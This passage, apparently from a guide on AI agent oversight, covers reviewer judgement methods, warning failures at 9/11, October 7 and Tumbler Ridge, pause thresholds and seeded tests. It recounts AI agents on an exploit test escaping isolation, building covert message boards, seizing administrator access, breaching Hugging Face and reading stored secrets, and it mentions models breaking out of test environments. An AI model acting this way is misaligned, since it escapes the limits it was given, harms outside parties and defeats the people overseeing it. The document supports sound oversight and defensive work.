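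A premortem takes three people about 15 minutes each, or the time to read four or five transcripts. It is more useful before a run starts, when the team can still change the network or the staffing, than 30 hours into it.

### Devil's advocacy

A devil's advocate argues against a conclusion that everyone else accepts. *ATP 2-33.4* has the advocate set out the conclusion and its evidence, pick the assumption that looks weakest, examine the data for gaps and possible deception, and present the best case for an alternative. In the example, a second reviewer would argue that the address belongs to a real company and that the agent knows it. The second reviewer has to study the transcript first, which would probably take at least half an hour, plus the discussion.

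According to the Army manual, the exercise can show that the analysis should start again, that it needs more work in places, or that it deserves more confidence. The last conclusion is risky because it depends on how hard the advocate tried. Suppose one conclusion in five is wrong. If the advocate finds the flaw in half of the wrong ones and never objects to a correct one, a conclusion that survives has an 11% chance of being wrong. If a token effort finds only one flaw in ten, the chance is still 18%, yet the team may feel just as reassured. The Ministry of Defence also warns against paying "lip service" to the role, and advises rotating the job and giving it to someone not closely involved in the plan.

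Researchers disagree about whether an assigned advocate can replace a person who really disagrees. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups with a sincere dissenter to groups with one of three versions of a devil's advocate. Sincere dissent stimulated better thinking than any of the three. RAND's review cites this work for the finding that devil's advocacy does not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes makes them more confident in the view they already preferred.

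The evidence in favour of assigning a critic comes largely from business research. Charles Schwenk and Richard Cosier, for example, tested from 1980 onwards whether people made better predictions when they received a critique along with an expert's advice. This evidence is compatible with the research comparing assigned critics with sincere ones, because an assigned critic can be better than none but worse than a sincere one.

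A sincere objection is also evidence that a decision is wrong, even before anyone hears the reasons for it. Suppose a colleague objects to 30% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. An objection is then six times as likely when the decision is wrong. An advocate whose job is to object does so every time, so listeners can learn only from the advocate's argument.

After 1973, Israel's military intelligence created a review department widely known as Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, wrote in 2007 that its staff were experienced officers whose papers went straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. *Military Practice*, from the training company Red Team Thinking, traces formal red teaming in the CIA, the US Army and NATO back to this department.

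The department still existed in October 2023, so having an official devil's advocate is not enough to prevent surprise, but it is unclear why this one failed. If its officers shared the belief that Hamas was deterred, the remedy would be to choose more independent people, but if they argued against that belief and commanders did nothing, better advocates would not have helped. Most of the department's papers remain secret, so outsiders cannot count how often it was right or how often it changed a decision. The junior soldiers and analysts who warned about Hamas were ignored even though they were sincere and had specific evidence.

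A former member of US Central Command's red team describes a similar problem in War on the Rocks. Commanders and planners struggled with uncomfortable analysis even when they recognised it was valid. One example is the command's 2013 planning for Afghanistan, which relied on an assumption about what Afghan security forces would be able to do. Those forces collapsed in 2021. The writer attributes the decline of red teaming to a lack of time and resources and to resistance to being challenged. An AI company close to a release date is likely to face all three problems.

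### What the reviews of structured techniques conclude

Three reviews of structured techniques as a group reached different conclusions. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, assessed 12 core techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. It found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy.

For a pilot review published in 2016, RAND examined finished intelligence papers rather than experiments. Of 63 papers, 18 visibly used a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, which tended to assume that current trends would continue. A 2023 review of three techniques found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy, but none for ACH.

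| Review | Material | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Coulthart | Published research, mostly from outside intelligence | Mixed, including creativity and quality of analysis |
| RAND | 63 finished intelligence papers | Meeting the agencies' own standards for good analysis, apart from accuracy and consistency over time |
| 2023 review | Published experiments on three techniques | Mixed, including less bias and better judgements |

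The disagreement over ACH arises partly because Coulthart wrote before the larger and less favourable trials of 2018 to 2020. His own findings also count against the method. ACH centres on looking for evidence against hypotheses, but he concluded that weighing evidence seems to matter more. A very small experiment, with 21 graduate students, suggested the same.

RAND's pilot does not bear on that dispute, since none of the 18 papers explicitly used ACH or devil's advocacy. Its main result is also close to circular, because a paper built around alternative scenarios will discuss more outcomes than one that is not. The reviewers did not check which papers turned out to be right, and the analysts who used a technique may also have had more time. RAND presented the pilot as a way to show how a larger study could be done, but the agencies did not fund one.

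Evidence supports brainstorming, but only in a modified form. Coulthart found that working face to face makes people less creative, in line with Diehl and Stroebe's results. A review team should therefore collect written ideas before it meets.

Coulthart also surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency, and a third said they never used structured techniques. Training in the techniques and belief in their value predicted use, but time pressure did not. This is surprising because almost all the analysts RAND interviewed complained about how long the techniques take. Analysts may be using lack of time partly as an excuse to avoid methods they do not find helpful.

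### Correcting and averaging probabilities

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested a different remedy with the fifty British analysts, correcting their probabilities afterwards rather than trying to change how they reasoned. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes had added up to about 165% on average.

The researchers replaced each analyst's answers with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, an analyst who says 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% has 20 points too many, so the method takes five from each answer, giving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. A simpler method divides each answer by the total:

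corrected probability = original probability / sum of all the original probabilities

| Probabilities | Average error |
|---|---|
| Analysts' original answers | 23 points |
| Corrected to the closest set that adds up | 15 points |
| Corrected by dividing by the total | 13 points |
| Closest set, then averaged across all 50 analysts | 9 points |

Averaging the corrected answers removed 61% of the original error. Most of the benefit came from small groups. Adding a second analyst made a smaller error significantly more likely, as did adding a third, but no single addition after that did. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not help.

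These gains look larger than they are. The right answers were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, so someone who knew nothing and answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points on average. Correction alone brought the analysts to about that level. The error of random numbers also fell, from 33 points to 21. But the analysts evidently had some knowledge to pool, because the average of all 50 was more accurate than answering 25% for every tribe. Averaging also improved the order in which they ranked the tribes, which it did not do for random numbers.

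Correction is also unnecessary for the simplest question a reviewer faces, which is a choice between two explanations. When the analysts judged only whether the man was friendly or hostile, their two probabilities already added up to nearly 100%. The problem arises with three or more explanations.

Suppose three reviewers independently judge the reply from the unknown address. Their original answers are in brackets, followed by those answers divided by the total.

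| Explanation | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It came from a test machine | (60%) 50% | (50%) 33% | (70%) 70% | 51% |
| The agent got outside by accident | (40%) 33% | (50%) 33% | (20%) 20% | 29% |
| The agent got outside deliberately | (20%) 17% | (50%) 33% | (10%) 10% | 20% |

Every reviewer thinks a test machine is at least as likely as any other explanation, so a discussion would probably settle on that and let the run continue. But averaging the reviewers' estimates gives a 49% chance that the agent is outside the network, which is ample reason to pause the run.

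The average is usually closer to the truth than a typical reviewer's estimate because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the agent turns out to be outside in 40% of comparable cases, the three reviewers are off by 16 points on average, but their pooled answer is off by 9. If the true figure is 20%, all three are too high, so averaging doesn't reduce the error. Reviewers are more likely to share errors when they have seen each other's answers, so they should write down their numbers separately.

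Averaging also preserves a lone dissenter's view better than a vote. If two reviewers put the danger at 1% and the third at 40%, a vote closes the case, while the average is 14%. But the third reviewer may have noticed something the others missed, so the team should ask about a gap that wide before relying on the average.

Some evidence from real intelligence work supports pooling. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that forecasts from a classified US prediction market, where analysts could see the group's current estimate, were substantially more accurate than forecasts the agencies had made in the usual way. Mandel and Alan Barnes found that Canadian analysts' forecasts were too cautious and that moving them closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the error. Adjusting reviewers' estimates this way is riskier than pooling them. If the reviewers have no record of how their own estimates turned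 out, the adjustment could lower a worrying 10% to a negligible 3%.

### An order of preference for a small team

The order below depends mostly on reviewer time, which is estimated. No published trial appears to have tested any of these aids on people reviewing AI agents' transcripts.

| Aid | Where it helps | Reviewer time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Indicator list | Triage, and decisions about stopping a run | A few hours once, then very little | No trials of accuracy, but a team can measure its own rates |
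| 2. Key assumptions check | Interpretation, before closing a doubtful flag | 10 minutes | No trials of accuracy |
| 3. Averaging three reviewers, with correction if needed | Interpretation, when the facts stay unclear | 20 minutes beyond the first reading | The best of the five, though from other tasks |
| 4. Premortem | Before a risky run starts | 45 minutes in total | Lowers confidence; effect on accuracy unknown |
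| 5. Assigned devil's advocate | Before a decision that is hard to reverse | At least 30 minutes, plus discussion | Better than no critic in business experiments, worse than sincere dissent |

Averaging judgements has the strongest evidence behind it, but it ranks third because two more people have to read the transcript, and a fact from the logs would often make their opinions unnecessary. The devil's advocate ranks last mainly because a small team can more easily ask whether anyone already disagrees. A full red team needs too many people for a small team to run one, since the Ministry of Defence considers six ideal and thinks that groups of fewer than four begin to lack diversity of thought.

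At hour 30, the reviewer should pause the agent and find out who owns the address. If the logs don't show the owner, two colleagues should read the transcript and write down their own probabilities before anyone restarts the run.

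## How a reviewer's concern reaches someone who can act

A reviewer can pause an agent only if the company has given reviewers that power. Otherwise the reviewer has to persuade someone else, who may be asleep or responsible for finishing the run on time. Some warnings never reach anyone with the authority to act, and others reach someone who decides not to.

### Separate offices before 9/11

On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, sent a memo to headquarters and to two agents in New York about suspicious men taking flight training in Arizona. He said Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, and suggested compiling a list of the schools and looking into their foreign students' visas. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks and that the New York office did nothing with it.

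The next month, a flight school in Minnesota reported Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with little flying experience who wanted to learn to handle a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him on 16 August for overstaying his visit. FBI agents in Minneapolis wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters thought there was too little evidence linking him to a foreign group to get a warrant. A Minneapolis supervisor told headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center. George Tenet, the CIA director, heard about the case on 23 August, but the FBI's acting director did not hear about it before the attacks.

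The CIA had known since early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda operative, had a US visa, and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put them on the terrorist watchlist until 24 August 2001. An FBI analyst then asked the New York office to find Mihdhar, but marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days. The request went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. A more experienced investigator wanted to join the search, but the analyst told him the rules on sharing intelligence forbade it. The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood those rules. Both men were on the plane that hit the Pentagon on 11 September, well before the 30 days were up.

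The Commission did not think that acting on the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, partly because Williams had been more worried about bombs on aircraft than about suicide pilots. But the memo might have led headquarters to take Moussaoui more seriously. The Commission's broader criticism was that nobody was in charge of the whole case, with the power to get information from any agency, assign the work and take obstacles to someone who could remove them.

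The "routine" label did as much harm as the confusion over secrecy, because whoever labels a concern decides how long it can wait, often before anyone has understood it.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 followed several internal warnings at OpenAI. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they could exploit software flaws, and were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

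| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | OpenAI does not say whom the team told or what it had the power to decide. |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board. | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
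| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service. | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs. |
| 7 July | The service was running again with the known holes closed. | The cybersecurity tests resumed. OpenAI does not say who approved this. |
| 11 to 13 July | Nobody noticed that agents were breaking into Hugging Face. | Nothing |
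| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity, which responders linked to ExploitGym. | They began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert. |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. | They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. |

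The responders of 27 June knew about the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about it eight days later, or at least did not know that it mattered. This part of the story is the most like 2001. The leaders saw a break-in to one service and repaired that service. If they had also known that agents had been finding ways to talk to one another and reach the internet since May, they would have had more reason to expect the agents to find another way. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

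The advice of 27 June is harder to explain as a failure of communication, because the responders had the right explanation for the alert and still saw no need to stop the run. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert about network scanning may have looked to them like the test working as intended. OpenAI has not given the reason, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. It is also unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves or could only advise someone who could.

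The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which relied on AI to read most of the transcripts, examined the agents' behaviour and did not cover the first warning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, say the period began on 26 June. Both dates are after late May, when a team had the concern, and nobody from outside has examined what happened to it.

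OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" and acknowledged that weak escalation had contributed to the incident. Hindsight bias may make the May observation look more alarming than it was, but the stronger wording seems right for 27 June, because by then the responders had already connected the scanning, the message board and the test.

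Stopping the runs took a long time even once people were worried. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. About two hours and forty minutes later, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

A year earlier, OpenAI had to decide whether to escalate a concern about a person rather than an agent. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. The managers decided against it. The company judged that the account did not meet its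 threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and banned the account instead.

On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school, injured around two dozen other people and killed herself. These figures come from Bond's (2026) NPR report, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Some other accounts give nine deaths because they include the attacker.

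The managers may have applied their threshold correctly. The attack came eight months after the flag, so the danger in June 2025 was probably not imminent in the ordinary sense. If so, the fault was in the rule, which allowed nothing between closing the account and calling the police. Closing the account also meant that OpenAI lost track of the user, who opened a second account that the company found only after the attacker's name became public.

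Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to see a possible risk of imminent violence. O'Leary (2026) wrote that under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account to the police.

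OpenAI did not say when it had made this change, although Global News asked repeatedly. The date matters because O'Leary described work on the criteria that began "several months ago". If the new threshold was in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied it to cases it had already closed, and by its own account would have referred this one to the police. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March the minister asked the company to apply the new threshold to every message it had flagged in the past year. Any team that lowers a threshold should recheck its old flags without being asked, since they are already on file and sorted.

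Who made the decision in 2025 is in dispute. Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. Bond quotes Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, denying this. He says that the investigators report to him and that the head of the other team had no part in the original decision. British Columbia has also sued, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province is asking for a court order to change how OpenAI handles such conversations. No court has yet tested these claims. A company that records who made such a decision and why could settle a dispute like this quickly.

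A lower threshold also has drawbacks. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 accounts a year that describe violence, two of those users will attack someone, and the police can prevent half of the attacks they hear about. Referring all 1,000 would prevent one attack and send the police to 998 people who would have hurt nobody. Many people would accept that, but some of the visits would go badly, and people in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them. Holding companies liable for what they fail to report also creates risks, as michaelgeist.ca (2026) argues.

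OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no earlier figure, so readers cannot tell how much difference the new criteria made. The count also does not show how many referrals concerned a real danger.

### The price of false alarms

In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in May. Elazar, the army's chief of staff, took them seriously, raised the alert and called up some reservists. Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. No attack came, and published estimates of what the preparations cost range from about $10 million to $35 million. Zeira's reputation rose and Elazar's suffered. When similar signs appeared in the autumn, Israel's leaders were more inclined to trust Zeira, and they did not order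 a general call-up of the reserves until the morning the war began.

The May alert is the standard example of the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people less willing to act on later ones, but it is weak evidence for that effect. The Conception would have encouraged the same delay in October even without the alert. Historians also disagree about whether Sadat was bluffing in the spring or meant to attack and postponed it, in which case the alarm was not clearly false. The alert also helped the army speed up the formation of new units that it needed in October.

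Better evidence comes from other fields. In experiments described in his 1984 book, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with an electric shock and then cancelled it, and their bodies reacted less to the next threat. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Their study compared places, so other differences between them may explain part of the difference in deaths.

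Professionals who can check an alarm for themselves may be less affected by false alarms. In another 2009 study, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 automatic warnings to American air traffic controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings did ignore more warnings, but there was no sign that they ignored the true ones or reacted to them more slowly. They could see the aircraft on radar and had often started dealing with the problem before the warning sounded.

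A responder at an AI company who gets only a message that a run is "high risk" resembles a resident hearing a tornado siren, while one who also gets the agent's commands and the list of systems it may use is closer to a controller with a radar screen. Sending the evidence with the alarm is therefore a fairly easy way to protect against the cry wolf effect.

Giving responders a probability may also help. In a 2015 study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided whether to salt a town's roads using advice from a computer that sometimes gave false alarms. Adding the probability of freezing improved both how often people followed the advice and how well they decided. Slightly reducing the false alarms had no significant effect on either. This is a reason to send responders a probability, such as the 13% in the credentials case, and not just an alarm.

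### When a pause is worth its cost

Whoever receives the warning has to compare the danger with the price of stopping. Let p be the probability that the run is dangerous, H the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the pause. Pausing is worthwhile when

p × H > C

so the threshold is C divided by H. Unlike the cost of a false escalation in the ACH example, C counts here whether or not the danger is real, because a paused run loses time either way. The amounts below are invented.

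| Situation | Cost of the pause | Harm it would prevent | Pause if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can resume where it stopped | $2,000 | $5 million | 0.04% |
| The run has to start again | $100,000 | $5 million | 2% |
| The run has to start again, and most of the harm is already done | $100,000 | $500,000 | 20% |

The first two rows differ only in whether the software can save the agent's state and continue later. Building that feature lowers the threshold fiftyfold, which probably improves safety more than urging responders to be brave. The third row is a reason to act early, since a pause is less useful once the agent has finished copying.

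False pauses also make staff less likely to trust later alerts. Suppose ten of them lower the chance that staff act on the next real alert from 90% to 80%, and that a pause at that alert would prevent $5 million of harm. The ten false pauses then add $500,000 in expected harm, or $50,000 each. Adding this to C raises the threshold from 0.04% to about 1% in the first row, and from 2% to 3% in the second. When the pause itself costs little, lost credibility may account for most of the total cost.

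The rule also assumes that the person deciding gives all of the harm its full weight. A responder at OpenAI who stopped a run would have to explain the delay to colleagues the next morning, while Hugging Face would suffer most of the damage from a run that should have been stopped. If the responder gives harm to outsiders a tenth of its proper weight, the threshold in the second row rises from 2% to 20%. This can happen without bad faith, because the delay is certain and familiar while the harm is uncertain and unfamiliar. A company can correct for this by working out the threshold in advance, with harm to outsiders included, so that the responder doesn't have to do it in the middle of the night.

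### Thirty minutes to rule out danger

OpenAI has since changed the default, so staff no longer have to prove that a run is dangerous before they stop it. Its monitors now page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

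Toyota's factories have long worked in a similar way. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes over. If they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station, the line stops without anyone having to argue for it.

Whether staff should spend those 30 minutes checking or pause straight away depends on how fast the harm grows. Pausing at once costs C. Checking first costs nothing if the run is harmless, but if it is dangerous the company suffers a share q of the harm during the check and then pays for the pause as well. If the check gives the right answer, pausing at once is better when

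p × q × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a tenth of the harm happens in the first half hour. With the earlier figures, staff should pause a run before checking only if the chance of danger is above about 17% for a run that would have to start again, or 0.4% for one that can resume where it stopped. A single time limit for every alert is therefore rather crude. Half an hour of checking is reasonable when a pause would waste days of computing, but when an agent can resume, staff should usually pause it first and check afterwards.

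An agent can also do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July, credentials from a Hugging Face server were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after they first obtained secrets from it. The 30 minutes begin only once staff are notified, which OpenAI aims to do within another 30 minutes and could do sooner. A one-hour response would still be a great improvement on the five and a half hours of 19 July, and would have stopped the runs before the agents read the 956 secrets.

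The rule's main weakness is the ambiguous term "false positive". On 27 June the responders confirmed that agents were scanning the network, found out which test was responsible and concluded that it could continue. If a false positive is an alert about something that did not happen, the new rule would have required a pause that day. If it also includes real behaviour that staff consider harmless, the responders could have cleared the alert and let the run continue without breaking the rule. OpenAI should say which meaning it intends. A stricter wording would let staff continue only if they can show that the agent stayed within its permissions.

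The rule also applies only to alerts the monitor puts in the top category. No real conversation reached that level in OpenAI's five months of monitoring its coding agents. That may mean that pages will be rare enough for staff to take each one seriously, or that the category is too narrow. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page. Without it, the test keeps running.

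OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and the monitors that read such reasoning were not running on these tests. But OpenAI's blog post says the company used lessons from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the present monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same incident it had used to improve it, which makes the result weaker evidence. An incident the engineers had not seen would be a fairer test. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many harmless runs would have triggered the same page.

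More importantly, people at OpenAI already had more notice than that. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the observation in late May came about six weeks before it. An extra page in July would have helped only if the person who answered it had stopped the run, and the person on call in June had advised against stopping it. The change in the default therefore probably matters more than the change in the monitor. Rerunning transcripts cannot test the default, but OpenAI could test it by sending staff a realistic page without telling them it is a drill, and recording how long they take to pause the run.

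### Authority to stop and authority to restart

OpenAI plans to set out who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Approving a restart deserves the strictest rule, because the decision of 7 July was to restart. By the same arithmetic as before, a run worth pausing at a 2% chance of danger should not resume until the chance is below 2%. Closing the hole the agents had used was not enough to show that the chance had fallen that far. Somebody had to estimate how likely the agents were to find another hole, and the people who had watched them in May and June were best placed to do so.

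A small team can let any reviewer on duty pause a run without permission, and require a second person, who is not responsible for the run's deadline, to approve the restart. That person should first read every earlier concern about the same model or test, so the concerns need to be in one place. A shared log recording the date, the evidence, who decided and why would have shown the May observation and the June finding to the leaders who dealt with the outage in July. Each entry might take a reviewer five minutes.

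Formal permission to raise concerns is of little use to people who expect to suffer for doing so. *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) describes testimony from Israeli soldiers and border lookouts, published in August 2026 by families affected by the October 7 attack. Some of the soldiers and lookouts said they were still afraid to raise warnings. The testimony cannot show how common this fear is, but it comes almost three years after the army learned how dangerous it was to ignore its lookouts.

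If reviewers use the right threshold, most pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. At a 2% chance of danger, 49 out of 50 pauses stop a harmless run. Judging reviewers by how often they were right will teach them to wait until they are sure, so managers should instead ask whether the evidence at the time justified the pause. Managers should also review the concerns that didn't lead to a pause and make sure that whoever raised each one got an answer.

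## How to find out what the reviewers are missing

Managers can only review concerns that somebody raised. A team hears about most of its false alarms but few of its misses, so it gets far more evidence that its monitor is too sensitive than that it is not sensitive enough.

The number of flags doesn't help much either. The sensitive monitor in the earlier example catches nine of the ten dangerous transcripts a day and raises about 1,000 false alarms. If a faulty update left it catching only one of the ten, the daily total would fall from about 1,009 flags to about 1,001. The number of false alarms could vary by 30 or so from day to day by chance, so nobody would notice the drop.

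Even the record of false alarms can be wrong. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that human reviewers had dismissed some flags on training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A mistake like this is counted as a false alarm, and engineers who then adjust the monitor to raise fewer such alarms will make it miss real problems.

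### Random checks of unflagged transcripts

The most direct way to look for misses is to draw unflagged transcripts at random and read them. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts is dangerous, the chance of drawing n of them without finding a dangerous one is

(1 − p)^n

For 3,000 transcripts, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%. If p were larger, the reader would have found something more than 95% of the time. So a team that reads 3,000 and finds nothing can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of unflagged transcripts are dangerous. Statisticians estimate this upper limit as about 3/n after n clean items, a shortcut called the rule of three.

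A limit of 0.1% is weak when danger is rare, because it still allows about 1,000 dangerous transcripts in a million. The sensitive monitor flags nine dangerous transcripts a day, which on this evidence alone could be all of them or fewer than 1%. The check would also take 500 hours at ten minutes per transcript. To lower the limit to ten in a million, the team would have to read 300,000 transcripts and find no dangerous ones, which would take 50,000 hours.

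The calculation assumes that readers recognise every dangerous transcript. If they recognise only 70%, the limit rises to about 1,400 in a million. They may do worse, since people miss more targets when targets are rare, and a sample of unflagged transcripts contains almost none. The sample also has to come from everything the agents did. If an outside contractor keeps some of the logs, a random sample of the company's own archive gives no information about them.

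The 500 hours are more useful if the team spends them on transcripts where an agent could do the most harm. Suppose that in 10,000 of the million transcripts the agent had both passwords and internet access. If the team read 3,000 of those and found nothing dangerous, it could be 95% confident that the group contained at most eight dangerous transcripts. It would learn nothing about the other 990,000, so it should still draw part of its sample from the full million, in case it is wrong about where the danger lies.

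### What seeded tests measure

A seeded test uses planted transcripts for which the team already knows the right answer. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their estimated hit rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%. If they catch 160 of 200, the interval narrows to 74% to 85%. Fifty planted transcripts are enough to show that a review process barely works, but too few to tell whether a new shift pattern has lowered the hit rate by five points.

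The result also depends on where the team inserts the seeds. Seeds placed in the reviewers' queue test only the reviewers. With the strict monitor from the earlier example, reviewers would recognise 70% of the seeds they opened. If the team instead put 50 seeds among the raw transcripts, the monitor would flag 30, and the reviewers would have time to open 28 and would recognise about 20. The hit rate that matters for safety is that of the whole process, about 40%.

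### Evidence from airport X-rays

Airports have used seeded tests for more than twenty years. In a technique called threat image projection, software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the computer shows a message that the threat was fictional, and the bag goes through. The computer also shows a message when the screener misses the threat, which is feedback that screeners would almost never get from real bombs.

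In 2007 Adrian Schwaninger, Franziska Hofer and Olive Wetter used the records to show that computer-based training improved screeners' detection at work. In 2016 Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez found from the records that when the checkpoint was busy, screeners missed more of the images as a session went on. Hofer and Schwaninger concluded in 2005 that the records are reliable for judging one person only if they cover many images from a large and varied library, so a review team that plants five transcripts a month should not use the results to rank its staff.

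None of this shows how well screeners detect real bombs, because too few real ones turn up for a comparison. Tests with physical objects can produce much worse results. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered body scanners and hand searches as well as X-rays, and the testers were trying to avoid detection. A projected image tests only whether the screener recognises a threat on the screen.

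### Seeded tests for AI reviewers

Reid and colleagues recommend much the same for people who approve AI agents' actions. An organisation would insert synthetic failures, outputs known to be bad and replays of near misses into the approval queue, and track the share that people catch. For past cases without an obvious right answer, they suggest comparing judgements made with plenty of time against those reviewers make under their normal load, to measure how much the workload harms their judgement. They report no trial results for this proposal, and they present such tests as a way to find known types of failure. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts was a seeded test of this kind, although it used paid testers rather than a professional review team.

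Developers have better material for seeds than airports do. Anthropic, for example, has transcripts of real attacks by its own models. It has published the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so reviewers might recognise that case unless someone changed the details. Developers can also produce new cases. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, and in simulations the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems.

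The misbehaviour in those transcripts is realistic because the model chose it, but a second language model invented the computers' replies. Anthropic notes that supposedly human messages in its simulations can read as if a language model had written them. A reviewer who learns to spot that style will score well on seeds without getting better at spotting danger. Worse, a reviewer who expects seeds may mistake a real attack for a test. To prevent this, reviewers should treat every case as real, and the software should identify a seed only after they have recorded a verdict.

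Seeds also take time from real flags. The team in the earlier example reads 100 flags a day from the strict monitor and catches four dangerous transcripts. If five of the 100 were seeds, it would catch about 3.8 a day, so it would miss about two more dangerous transcripts over a ten-day test with 50 seeds. However, the seeds would make dangerous items nearly twice as common in the queue, which might make reviewers more alert. If their recognition rate rose from 70% to 74%, that would offset the loss. Nobody appears to have measured whether seeds improve recognition in transcript review.

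### Estimating unfound cases from two searches

Two independent searches of the same transcripts can give an estimate of how many real cases remain, which seeds cannot do. Ecologists count animals this way. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one search finds 20 dangerous transcripts and another finds 15, with ten in common. The first search found ten of the second search's 15 cases, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all cases, then its 20 are two-thirds of a total of 30:

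estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the searches found 25 different cases, so about five are probably still missing. With such small numbers, the true total could easily be from 25 to about 36. A small change in the number of cases that both searches found would change the estimate a lot.

| Cases that both searches found | Different cases found | Estimated total | Estimated number still unfound |
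|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 32 | 100 | 68 |

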